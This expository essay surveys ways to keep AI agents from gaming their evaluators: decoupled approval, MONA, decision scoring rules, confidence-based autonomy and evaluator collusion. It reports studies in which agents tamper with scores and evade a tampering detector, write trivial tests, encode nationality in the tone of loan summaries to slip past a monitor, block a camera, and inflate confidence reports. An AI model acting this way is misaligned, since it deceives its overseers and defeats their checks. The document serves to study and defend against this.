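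Some assumption about the corruption is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved that no agent can be sure of doing well if the observed reward can differ arbitrarily from the true one. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mirror world replaces every true reward r with 1 − r and changes the corruption so that the agent observes the same numbers.

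Suppose an honest reviewer scores careful work 0.8 and rushed work 0.5. In the mirror world, the true values are 0.2 and 0.5, but the reviewer reports 1 minus the truth, so the agent sees the same scores and must behave the same way. If it always works carefully, it loses nothing in the first world and 0.3 per job in the second. If it always rushes, the losses are reversed. It minimizes its worst-case loss by choosing between the two with a coin toss, which loses an average of 0.15 per job in each world. Likewise, the theorem shows that every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy.

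Everitt and colleagues also introduced the general idea of decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent can learn about a state's reward without being in that state. An ordinary agent observes a state's reward only while in it, so if a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the agent has no other observation to check it against. A decoupled agent can compare observations made from different states. Suppose that corruption depends only on where the agent is when it makes an observation, and that at most q states are corrupt. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, since most of those observations must be correct. If at most two states are corrupt, for example, observations from five states are enough.

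Decoupled approval needs less information because it uses only reports from the agent's current situation, but it has no majority to outvote a reviewer who has become lenient about one kind of work.

### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks represents the agent's score. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next score, and moving the other corrupts all later scores in the episode.

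In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door that has a large apple worth 10 points behind it. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

The approval scores came from a neural network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, in a version of the task where the agent couldn't alter its score. The network estimated how much total reward would follow each action, and the approval was that estimate minus the average over all actions. It was not designed to detect or penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

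| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from scores it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

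The fall from 78 to 26 percent among the Q-learning agents reflects two changes together, from rewards to approval and from long-range planning to myopia. The myopic agents no longer made detours to tamper. They collected apples as intended until their route took them past the blocks, and then moved the blocks if this immediately raised the score.

Decoupling caused the falls from 26 to 12 percent with Q-learning and from 18 to 6 percent with policy gradients, since the agents in each pair differed only in whether the evaluator scored the action taken or one drawn separately. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is probably the rate at which agents knock them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched this rate. The decoupled Q-learning agent tampered twice as often, and the researchers suggest that its correction for query probabilities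 may work less well with neural networks.

In the detector row, the designer penalises tampering but leaves the incentive in place. The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples, and it ended the episode whenever it judged tampering more likely than not. It caught every instance of tampering by a separate agent that tampered in the usual way. But the agent trained against it learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46 percent of the time. The difference between 84 and 78 percent means little, because results for ordinary learning varied by 20 percent between training runs. When the researchers added the detector to the agent that couldn't alter its score, tampering fell from 6 to 2 percent, so a detector can still be useful once the incentive is gone.

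Decoupling made no visible difference in a second task, where the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others. Agents trained by ordinary learning tampered in 68 percent of episodes, while agents trained on approval tampered in 1 to 3 percent, with or without decoupling. The evaluator in this task had been trained to disapprove of tampering. Decoupling therefore seems to matter most when the evaluator can't recognise tampering and the opportunity to tamper lies on the agent's normal route.

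These results average two training runs per agent, and the evaluator was close to ideal. It could rate any action instantly over roughly 100 million steps, which no human could do. A person would also find it harder to judge an action that the agent didn't take, because they would have to imagine its results. Kumar and colleagues add that REALab offers far fewer ways to tamper than the real world, and that its blocks are less closely connected to the task than human evaluators usually are.

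### Leave the foresight to the evaluator

Some scores exist only for actions the agent has actually taken, such as the profit from a sale, so the designer can't always decouple them. *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps the score attached to the action taken and changes only how far ahead the agent's reward reaches. An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximises

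r(s, a) + expected total of all later rewards

A MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only because an evaluator thought each step worthwhile.

Suppose the agent has two jobs, and lobbying takes effect only on the second. If the agent rushes the first job and lobbies, it scores 5 on that job, and careful work on the second scores 8 + 6 = 14. The agent could instead spend part of the first job building a reference library. This lowers the first score to 6 but improves the second job, which then deserves a 12.

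| What the agent does on the first job | First score | Total of both scores | First score plus approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | 8 | 16 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| Rushes and lobbies | 5 | 19 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Builds the library | 6 | 18 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

An ordinary agent lobbies, because that gives the highest total. A purely myopic agent works carefully but never builds the library. The MONA agent builds it, because the reviewer can see that it will add 4 points to the next job. The MONA agent doesn't lobby as long as the reviewer sees no benefit to the work in it, even if the reviewer doesn't recognise it as lobbying.

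The short horizon also removes a reason for the agent to guard its evaluators, because the scores they give later don't enter its reward. In Holtman's car factory, an agent that counted only the present step's cars wouldn't give up 2 points to lobby for a delay. A short-horizon agent could still resist correction if the current evaluator approved of resistance.

### Three tests of MONA

The researchers built three settings in which an agent could prepare a trick in one step and benefit from it in a later one. In each setting, they compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. They reported most results as curves.

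In one experiment, the agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, and the program's reward was the share of the agent's tests that it passed. With ordinary learning, the agent came to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on tests that the researchers had held back.

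**Deciding on loans.** The same model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. In the data the researchers generated, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA earned about 0.4. The ordinary agent earned more, while keeping its average monitor penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed.

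**Blocking a camera.** In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four board earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step it took. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so the agent was meant to deliver only one box. An agent that first pushed a box in front of the camera could deliver both. Agents with long planning horizons did this, but fully myopic agents with good approval didn't. MONA training also removed the habit from an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training, which shows that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

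The first result depends partly on the evaluator's preferences. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why a myopic agent wouldn't write trivial tests, given that trivial tests are correct. Lindner answered that the scoring model was told to judge correctness but probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. If the evaluator scores an honest first step and the first step of a trick equally, MONA gives the agent no reason to choose one over the other.

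### Approval must not depend on the outcome

In the two-job example, the reviewer could try to be more accurate by calculating approval from the score the second job actually receives. Lobbying would then earn 5 + 6 = 11, more than the 10 for building the library, so the agent would go back to lobbying. Calculating approval this way brings back the long horizon that MONA removed.

The MONA paper confirmed this in the loan setting. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result determined the summary's approval. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later self, but it still learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality.

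The MONA paper ranks ways of constructing approval by how closely the approval follows outcomes. In the safest, evaluators predict how they would finish the task themselves and judge whether the agent's step would help. This is also the most restrictive, because the evaluators must be able to complete the plan. Estimating how useful the step is to the agent, without observing what it does next, is less restrictive. A prediction market is riskier, because traders may foresee a high score that comes from a trick the designer hasn't noticed. Simulating the outcome is riskier still, and using the real outcome turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

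An evaluator who only imagines the outcome can make the same mistake. Filan discussed an objection from Richard Ngo about an AI system writing a book. Someone who reads the first paragraph might correctly predict that the book will sell well but not notice that it will be propaganda. Lindner agreed that a policy could exploit this and still be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find such a policy. The danger is greatest when evaluators are good at predicting scores but poor at identifying what produces them, as many prediction models are.

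*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried to replace ideal approval with learned approval. Heath first checked the published training records for the neural-network version of the task. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and collected extra reward in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent blocked the camera and collected extra reward in 0.0 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath then trained two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

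In the best run with learned approval, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and with longer training the agent could either become competent or learn to cheat.

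### What the short horizon costs

In theory, MONA need not make the agent perform worse. If approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would earn after each action, the myopic agent is optimal. If approval instead equals the future reward that an expert would earn after each action, the agent chooses the best action at each step given that the expert would take over afterwards. It therefore does at least as well as the expert, whereas an agent that imitated the expert could at best match it.

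The agent can perform worse under this method when a good plan makes no sense to the evaluators. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a champion player. Experts at first took the move for a mistake, so they would have been unlikely to approve it in training. Filan thought the example too pessimistic, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves. To measure the loss in performance, Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

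A designer can reduce the drawback of short planning by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead, but this makes more tricks possible. In Camera Dropbox, agents with noisy approval needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, and they still did it without cheating over a range of horizons. When the researchers changed the board so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agents could safely plan further ahead. But a designer usually won't know how many steps the shortest trick takes. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. The researchers constructed a case in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and one looking two steps ahead earns −91.

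For the systems of early 2025, the MONA paper recommended better monitoring instead of MONA, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. The paper developed MONA in advance because ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade the monitor, as it did in the loan setting.

### Tampering within a single step

MONA removes the incentive to prepare for later scores, but the agent can still gain by influencing the score of its present action, because that action affects both the immediate reward and the approval. In the original lobbying example, lobbying affects the score of the rushed job itself, which receives an 11. A MONA agent would therefore lobby, because 11 is higher than 8.

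The same thing happened in the programming tests. Even with thorough tests, an agent could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. This needed no preparation in the first step, so the short horizon didn't discourage it. The researchers limited it by penalising long programs. Flattery is a more familiar case. Lindner told Filan that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is already close to MONA, since it optimises one reply at a time, but a single reply can still flatter the user.

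The designer can make the steps smaller, which leaves less room for tampering in each one and makes it easier to judge. Lindner suggests using the largest step in which the agent couldn't do catastrophic or irreversible harm, such as an hour of research instead of a day. Smaller steps limit the damage but don't remove the incentive to influence the evaluators, and some kinds of influence take only a sentence.

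Where evaluators can score proposals, the designer can also decouple the approval by having them score an action drawn separately from the one the agent takes. If lobbying raises every score by 6, careful work again gets the highest score. If lobbying makes the reviewer lenient only about rushed work, the designer has to start with an agent that seldom lobbies, and shortening the steps doesn't help ensure that.

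## Elicit honest forecasts from someone who can sway the decision

Decoupled approval keeps the agent from choosing which of its actions the reviewer scores. Economists and computer scientists have worked out a closely related problem for paid forecasters. A designer has several options, can try only one, and asks an expert how likely each is to succeed. The designer uses the forecasts to choose an option and pays the expert for accuracy, but can check only the forecast for the option tried. The expert corresponds to the agent, and the observed outcome to the evaluator's judgement. The expert can influence which option the designer tries, but not how any option turns out.

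The payment comes from a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A rule is proper if experts expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. A flat payment of $5 is proper but gives no reason to be accurate, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. A standard strictly proper rule pays

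1 − (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An expert who believes an option will succeed with probability p, and forecasts r, expects to earn

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The forecast affects only the last term, so the expert does best by setting r = p.

### Why the expert talks down the better option

Suppose option A would succeed with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.1. The expert knows this, and the designer will try whichever option has the higher forecast. If the expert is honest, the designer tries A and the expert's expected score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If the expert instead forecasts 0.05 for A and an honest 0.1 for B, the designer tries B and the expert's expected score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The false forecast for A doesn't lower the expert's score, because the designer never tries A and so never checks that forecast. The designer's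 chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

The expert's only reason to oppose A is that its outcome is hard to predict. An honest expert's expected score, 1 − p(1 − p), is lowest when an option is equally likely to succeed or fail and highest when success or failure is certain. B is easy to forecast because it will almost surely fail.

The designer can't fix this by finding a strictly proper rule that pays the same for every option. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) covers ordinary scoring rules, rules for decisions and the payment schemes of mechanism design with a single theorem. In all of them, honesty is optimal only if the honest agent's expected reward is a convex function of its private information, meaning that the function's graph never bends downwards. For a strictly proper rule, the graph must curve upwards everywhere, so the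 expected reward can't be constant.

Competition between experts doesn't remove the problem. In a prediction market run by a scoring rule, experts take turns revising a public forecast, and each earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before. In 1999, Robin Hanson proposed running one such market for each option and canceling the markets for the options not tried. Chen and colleagues call this a decision market and give an example where it fails. In their example, the current forecast probability of making a profit is 2/3 for solar energy and 2/5 for wind energy. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes the probability for solar is 1/3.

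An honest correction would lead the company to invest in wind, and the expert would earn nothing because the wind forecast was already right. So the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance. The company then invests in solar, which the expert thinks is the worse investment, and the expert earns an expected 2/9 of a point for improving the solar forecast.

### Divide the score by the chance of trying the option

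The repair has two parts. The designer gives every option some chance of being tried, whatever the forecasts, and then divides the score by the chance that the tried option had. If option a has chance Rₐ and its forecast has expected score Sₐ, the expected payment is

Σ Rₐ × (Sₐ / Rₐ) = Σ Sₐ

where the sum runs over all the options. The chances cancel, so the expert expects the same payment as if the designer had tried every option and scored every forecast. Swaying the decision earns nothing, and a false forecast for any option lowers the total.

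Suppose the designer tries the option with the higher forecast 90 percent of the time and the other option 10 percent of the time. A forecast of 0.05 for A has an expected score of 1 − 0.24 − 0.55² = 0.4575, while the honest forecast for B still has an expected score of 0.91.

| Forecast for A | Designer always tries the higher forecast | Designer tries it 90 percent of the time | Same, with the score divided by the chance |
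|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.76 | 0.775 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.865 | 1.37 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the expert in the third column still gains by giving A a falsely low forecast. With the division, the expert earns 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 by being honest and about 1.37 by giving the false forecast. In the energy example, the same division would leave an honest expert's expected gain at 2/9, while an expert who claimed that wind has no chance would expect to lose about 0.1.

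Chen and colleagues use the term "decision scoring rule" for a formula like this, which depends on how the designer chose as well as on what happened. They compare the designer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the score on the marked question by its chance.

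They also prove that a decision market needs the random choice. Its decision rule must have full support, which means giving every option a positive chance after every possible set of forecasts. If a rule sometimes gave an option no chance, two experts who disagreed only about that option would expect the same payment from any given report. The same report would then be best for both, but it couldn't be honest for both. There are exceptions with a single expert, but any set of forecasts that rules out an option has others arbitrarily close to it that don't.

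Dividing the score by the chance that the option is chosen has much the same effect as decoupling. The forecaster can still affect how often each option is scored, but an option scored twice as often gets scores half as large. The Q-learning version of decoupled approval likewise weights by the inverse of the query's probability.

Both methods also cover only influence through the designer's choice, since Chen and colleagues assume that experts can't affect the future in any other way. If the expert in the example could sabotage A so that it was certain to fail, a forecast of 0 for A would score 1, and the expected payment would rise from 1.67 to 1.91. An agent has this opportunity if it does the job whose success it forecasts, or if it can lobby whoever records the outcome.

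### What the repair costs

The designer must sometimes try an option that looks worse. With a 90 to 10 split, the chance of success in the example is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, compared with 0.6 for always trying A. With a 99 to 1 split it is 0.595. The designer can make this loss as small as it likes by trying the worse-looking option less often.

But the payment for a choice grows as the choice becomes less likely. If the designer tries B and it fails, an honest expert's score is 0.99. The payment is then 9.9 points if B had a 10 percent chance of being chosen and 99 points if it had a 1 percent chance. The average payment is still 1.67, but a designer with a limited budget may be unable to pay, and an expert who dislikes risk may value a small chance of 99 points at less than its average.

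In a decision market, the experts' losses grow too. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) give the example of a trader who raises a forecast from 0.5 to 0.88 under a logarithmic score. If the predicted outcome doesn't happen, the trader loses about 1.43 points before the score is divided by the chance that the designer tries the option. If that chance was 1 percent, the loss becomes 143 points. Wang and Pfeiffer propose selling securities that pay 1 divided by this chance if the designer tries the option and the predicted outcome happens. Traders who only buy can then lose no more than the purchase price, but the designer can no longer know its worst loss in advance.

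The third drawback is that the random choice has to be credible. Suppose the designer promises to try the option with the lower forecast 10 percent of the time, but the expert expects it to try the other option every time, still dividing by 0.9. Honesty then earns 0.76/0.9 = 0.84 and understating A's prospects earns 0.91/0.9 = 1.01, so the expert lies again. This is a serious problem when the worse option is a harmful drug or an unsafe piece of software, because experts have good reason to doubt that anyone would choose it. However, the designer does not have to publish its exact chances and can even set them after seeing the forecasts. The expected payment is the same for all positive chances, so the experts need only trust that none of them is zero.

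Even then, the guarantee only covers each forecast taken separately, so an expert who trades several times may gain by misleading the others and correcting them later, as in ordinary prediction markets.

Decision scoring rules can also serve as rewards for learning systems. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used them in simulations where each agent held part of the information needed for a repeated choice. The agents learned to solve the problem from the scores of their own forecasts. But a reward that is usually small and occasionally very large is noisy, so making the chances tiny slows training.

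### Ways to avoid the random choice

If the designer needs only a good decision, it can ask one expert for a recommendation and follow it every time. The simplest payment is a share of the profit, which makes the expert want what the designer wants. Chen and colleagues show that the designer can also get an honest forecast for the recommended option, by choosing a scoring rule whose honest payment rises with the designer's own preference. In the example, it is enough to add one point for success:

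1 − (forecast − outcome)² + outcome

An honest expert then expects to receive 1 + p², which is 1.36 if the designer tries A and 1.01 if it tries B. The curve still bends upwards, which is necessary to reward honest forecasts, but it now also rises with the chance of success, so the expert recommends A and forecasts 0.6.

The designer learns nothing reliable about B from this method, and it works for only one expert. Combining the advice of several experts who disagree, and paying them for it, is still an open problem. The extra point also rewards measured success directly, so an expert who can tamper with the measurement has an incentive to do so, just as the agent had an incentive to lobby its reviewer.

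The designer can also have the experts forecast something it will observe whatever it decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) assumes that the designer already has a private signal about one of the options, such as the result of a small trial. The experts forecast what such a signal would show for each option, and the designer scores them against the signal it has. The designer can then always try the option that looks best, because its decision no longer affects anyone's payment.

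In their simulations, a signal is favourable with probability 2/3 if the option would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An expert who gives A a 0.6 chance of success and B a 0.1 chance should therefore forecast a favourable signal with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.53 for A and 0.37 for B. The designer can recover the expert's original probabilities by multiplying the unrounded forecasts by three and subtracting one. Agents trained on such scores performed about as well as a statistical model that had everyone's information.

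A weak signal also gives experts less incentive to be honest. Pretending that A has a 0.05 chance of success changes the signal forecast by only 0.18, so the lie lowers the expert's expected score by about 0.03 points when A is the option scored. The loss would be 0.30 if the designer scored the forecast of A's real outcome. The experts must not know which option the signal concerns, or they would have no reason to be careful about the others. They must also have no influence over the signal, but they would have some if the designer formed its opinion by reading their reports.

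A designer without a signal of its own can pay one expert a share of the profit to reveal their signal, then use it to score the other experts' forecasts. That expert must not make forecasts or collude with the forecasters. In Wang and Pfeiffer's last variant, the designer gets the signal from two experts and checks their reports against each other. This also works only if they don't collude.

### An expert with a stake in the decision

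So far the expert has cared only about the payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers experts who also benefit from particular decisions. For example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, and will hold a ceremony in the park if it is low and in a banquet hall if it is high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The location of the ceremony doesn't affect the rain, so the mayor can check the forecast either way and doesn't need to choose at random.

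Suppose the mayor books the hall when the forecast is at least 0.5. The forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.4 and values a booking at 0.3 points. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.76. A forecast of 0.5 lowers the expected score to 0.75 but gets the hall booked, for a total of 1.05.

Boutilier's compensation rule pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision taken. The mayor deducts 0.3 whenever she books the hall, so the false forecast is worth only 0.75. Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty the best policy exactly when it has this form. The deduction applies even when the hall is the right choice, because otherwise the forecaster would still gain by swaying the decision. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold, but must be able to verify afterwards which place she chose. If the decision also determined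 which forecast the designer could check, the designer could divide the score by the probability of choosing that option, then subtract the forecaster's gain from the decision.

An expert may refuse these terms. If the booking were worth 2 points to the forecaster and rain had a 0.8 chance, the forecaster would expect a score of 0.84 and a deduction of 2, and would owe the mayor 1.16 for an honest forecast. The mayor could pay the forecaster a fixed fee, whatever the forecast, without affecting honesty. But if the forecaster might otherwise stay silent and hope for a booking, the mayor may have to offer as much as the difference in value to the forecaster between the best and worst decisions. Boutilier therefore advises using experts whose interests are small or close to the designer's, or whom the designer can require to take part.

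The designer must also know how much the expert benefits from each decision. If it knows every benefit to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the designer estimates all the benefits in the same way, such as by always taking the midpoint. Small errors can still permit large lies. If the booking is worth 0.3 to the forecaster and the mayor deducts 0.26, the forecaster still gains 0.04 by getting the hall booked. A lie of size d lowers the expected score by d², so the forecaster will shift the forecast by up to 0.2 and report 0.5 for any belief between 0.3 and 0.5. Making the reward for accuracy a hundred times larger would reduce the maximum shift to 0.02. A small lie also does little harm, because it changes the decision only when the mayor is near her threshold, where she has little preference between the places.

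### Confidence reports that decide an agent's autonomy

AI agents that state their confidence before acting can be in the forecaster's position. A coding agent might say it is 92 percent sure that a change is correct, and its operator might let it proceed without review if the figure is high enough. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent whose reward is

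w_C × (accuracy score) + w_A × q(r) × R

where r is the reported confidence, q(r) is the chance that the operator lets the agent act alone, and R is the reward for the task. The weights w_C and w_A say how much accuracy and autonomous work count. The agent gets its accuracy score either way, but gets R only if it may act.

Suppose the operator permits every task with a reported confidence of at least t. An agent whose true chance of success is p < t loses w_C(t − p)² by claiming t and gains w_A R. It therefore inflates its report whenever

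w_A R > w_C(t − p)²

With a threshold of t = 0.9 and w_A R/w_C = 0.04, the agent reports 0.9 for every task whose true chance lies between 0.7 and 0.9. A larger weight on accuracy narrows this range but never eliminates it, because an agent just below the threshold can reach it by exaggerating only slightly. Lovén and colleagues prove that any permission rule that depends on the report stops the scoring rule from being strictly proper.

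Inflated reports are slow to detect because the operator has to compare stated confidence with the actual success rate over many tasks. The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation. By the bound in their proof, about 600 tasks are enough to detect an inflation of 0.1 with error rates of 5 percent, and about 60,000 are enough for an inflation of 0.01.

If some of the most useful actions fall below the confidence threshold, an agent faces a trilemma. It can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and get permission to act. Under a sharp threshold it can do any two, by reporting honestly and leaving some tasks to others, inflating its reports, or switching to easier actions that it can honestly report being sure of. The trilemma follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest report below the threshold doesn't get permission.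 The condition for inflation is more useful to the designer, who can use it to predict which reports will be false and by how much.

The operator can even use it to make the right decisions from false reports. Suppose the operator wants to permit tasks with at least a 0.7 chance of success, and w_A R/w_C is 0.04. It can then set the threshold at 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9. The agent will claim 0.9 for tasks with a true chance between 0.7 and 0.9 and report honestly on the rest, so the operator will permit exactly the tasks it wants to. This requires the operator to know the agent's stake, and the stake to be the same for every task. It also fails when the stake is large. If w_A R/w_C is 0.16, an agent with a 0.6 chance of success is willing to claim complete certainty, so no threshold can block the task.

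Trying options at random and dividing the accuracy reward by the chance of the option tried doesn't help here. It stops the accuracy reward from depending on the decision, but the agent's gain from permission is a separate part of its reward. A deduction like Boutilier's could cancel that gain, but it would also cancel the reward for doing the task, leaving the agent no reason to do it well.

To test the theory, Lovén and colleagues ran 540 configurations of an experiment in which a language model produced several answers to each task and a selection rule kept the one with the highest score. All five of their hypotheses were strongly supported, and the team replicated the results on two more families of open models. The largest effect sizes are partly due to how the team measured them. Selecting for such a reward favoured inflated confidence, but the experiment doesn't show how far full training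 would push an agent towards it.

They propose two solutions, both of which give up some autonomy. The designer can fix in advance which tasks the agent may do alone and send the rest to a more capable person or model. The designer must enforce this rule, because the agent would still gain by overstating its confidence. Alternatively, a separate critic can report the confidence and be rewarded for accuracy, but not for getting the agent permission. The critic then has no reason to exaggerate, but it must know as much about the agent's chances of success as the agent does. Its errors matter most near the threshold, where the share of unsuitable tasks it lets through grows in proportion to the size of the errors.

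## Keep the evaluators independent: auditors, bribes and pressure

The schemes so far rely on evaluators who would judge honestly if the agent didn't try to influence them. A critic rewarded only for accuracy, for example, has no reason to exaggerate unless someone gives it one. But evaluators also want to keep their jobs and help certain people, and the agent may have something to offer them. Economists therefore treat the evaluator as another party with its own interests, and consider its incentives as important as the agent's.

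### Why evaluators can't just ignore lobbying

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990), argue that when an organisation's managers have authority over decisions that staff care about, staff spend time trying to sway those decisions. Economists call these efforts influence activities. The organisation loses the time, makes some worse decisions, and takes on the drawbacks of whatever it does to limit the lobbying.

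Milgrom and Roberts assume that organisations ignore or punish lobbying wherever they can, but see two obstacles. Managers often depend on the affected staff for information, and they find it hard to keep a promise not to listen. A firm might promise to promote its most productive worker, but when the time comes it will prefer the candidate with the best credentials for the new job. Workers foresee this and neglect their current work to polish their credentials. Similarly, a reviewer might promise to ignore an agent's explanations, but once the work is done, a good explanation of an odd passage is worth hearing. The agent then has a reason to prepare persuasive explanations instead of better work.

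The organisation can instead limit what managers may decide. If it promotes people by seniority and keeps pay differences small, staff have less to gain by lobbying. It can also restrict communication between managers and the staff their decisions affect. But seniority rules put less qualified people in important jobs, and a manager who can't talk to staff misses useful information. Small pay differences, like a small bonus in Baker's model, also weaken the reward for good work.

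Milgrom (1987), in *Employment contracts, influence activities and efficient organization design*, concludes that organisations should limit discretion most where a decision matters a lot to the staff but little to the organisation. For example, if two agents submit equally good drafts, the choice between them may decide which agent gets the reward but hardly affect the designer, so the designer could toss a coin. But if one draft may contain a dangerous mistake, the designer needs the reviewer's judgement and must accept some risk of lobbying.

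### When a bribe fails

The agent in the lobbying example persuaded the reviewer, but it could also offer the reviewer something in return for a higher score. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models this with three parties: a principal (here the designer), a supervisor (the evaluator) and an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the agent that the principal lacks. The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't forge it, and the agent may pay to have it hidden. Tirole found that such collusion can greatly reduce supervision and communication within an organisation.

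Suppose false praise adds 6 points to the agent's reward, as lobbying did. The agent offers the evaluator a bribe that costs it b points. Only a fraction t of this reaches the evaluator, because secret payments are awkward to arrange and favours are often worth less to the person who receives them than they cost to provide. Let h be the amount by which the evaluator is better off reporting honestly when there is no bribe. Both sides gain from the deal if

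b < 6 and tb > h

The most the agent would pay is 6, which gives the evaluator 6t. No bribe can satisfy both sides if

h ≥ 6t

This is the collusion-proof condition. The 6 is the full value of the false praise, which raises the agent's score from 8 to 14. Unlike lobbying, a bribe takes no time away from the job, so even a careful agent might pay up to 6 points for that praise.

The designer could make honesty worthwhile by checking a random fifth of the scores and penalising the evaluator for any false ones. The expected penalty for a false score is then a fifth of the full penalty, so the full penalty must be at least 30t.

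| Fraction of the bribe that reaches the evaluator | Minimum value of honesty | Minimum penalty if the designer checks a fifth of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 30 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 15 |
| 1/10 | 0.6 | 3 |

The designer can also reduce t, for instance by keeping the agent from learning who its evaluator is. Making the reward less sensitive to the score would reduce the 6, but it would also weaken the incentive to work.

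Rewarding evaluators for every fault they report would make them more expensive to bribe, but it could lead to extortion if they can invent faults. Suppose an evaluator gains 3 points for reporting a fault and the agent loses 6. The evaluator can threaten to report a false fault unless a careful agent pays. The threat is credible because the evaluator would gain 3 points by carrying it out. Rewarding evaluators for agreeing with an independent check is safer, because they then lose by scoring too low as well as too high.

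The agent might also pay the evaluator not to look at the work. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from paying to have a finding misreported. They show that the designer can ignore the danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Otherwise, penalising only proven lies is not enough, because an evaluator who never looked can truthfully report finding nothing. The designer would also have to penalise evaluators for missing faults that a later check finds, even though some will have missed them honestly.

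### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to withdraw the certification of auditors who filed false reports. But a plant could still look for an auditor who would report what it wanted, and auditors gained business from a reputation for leniency.

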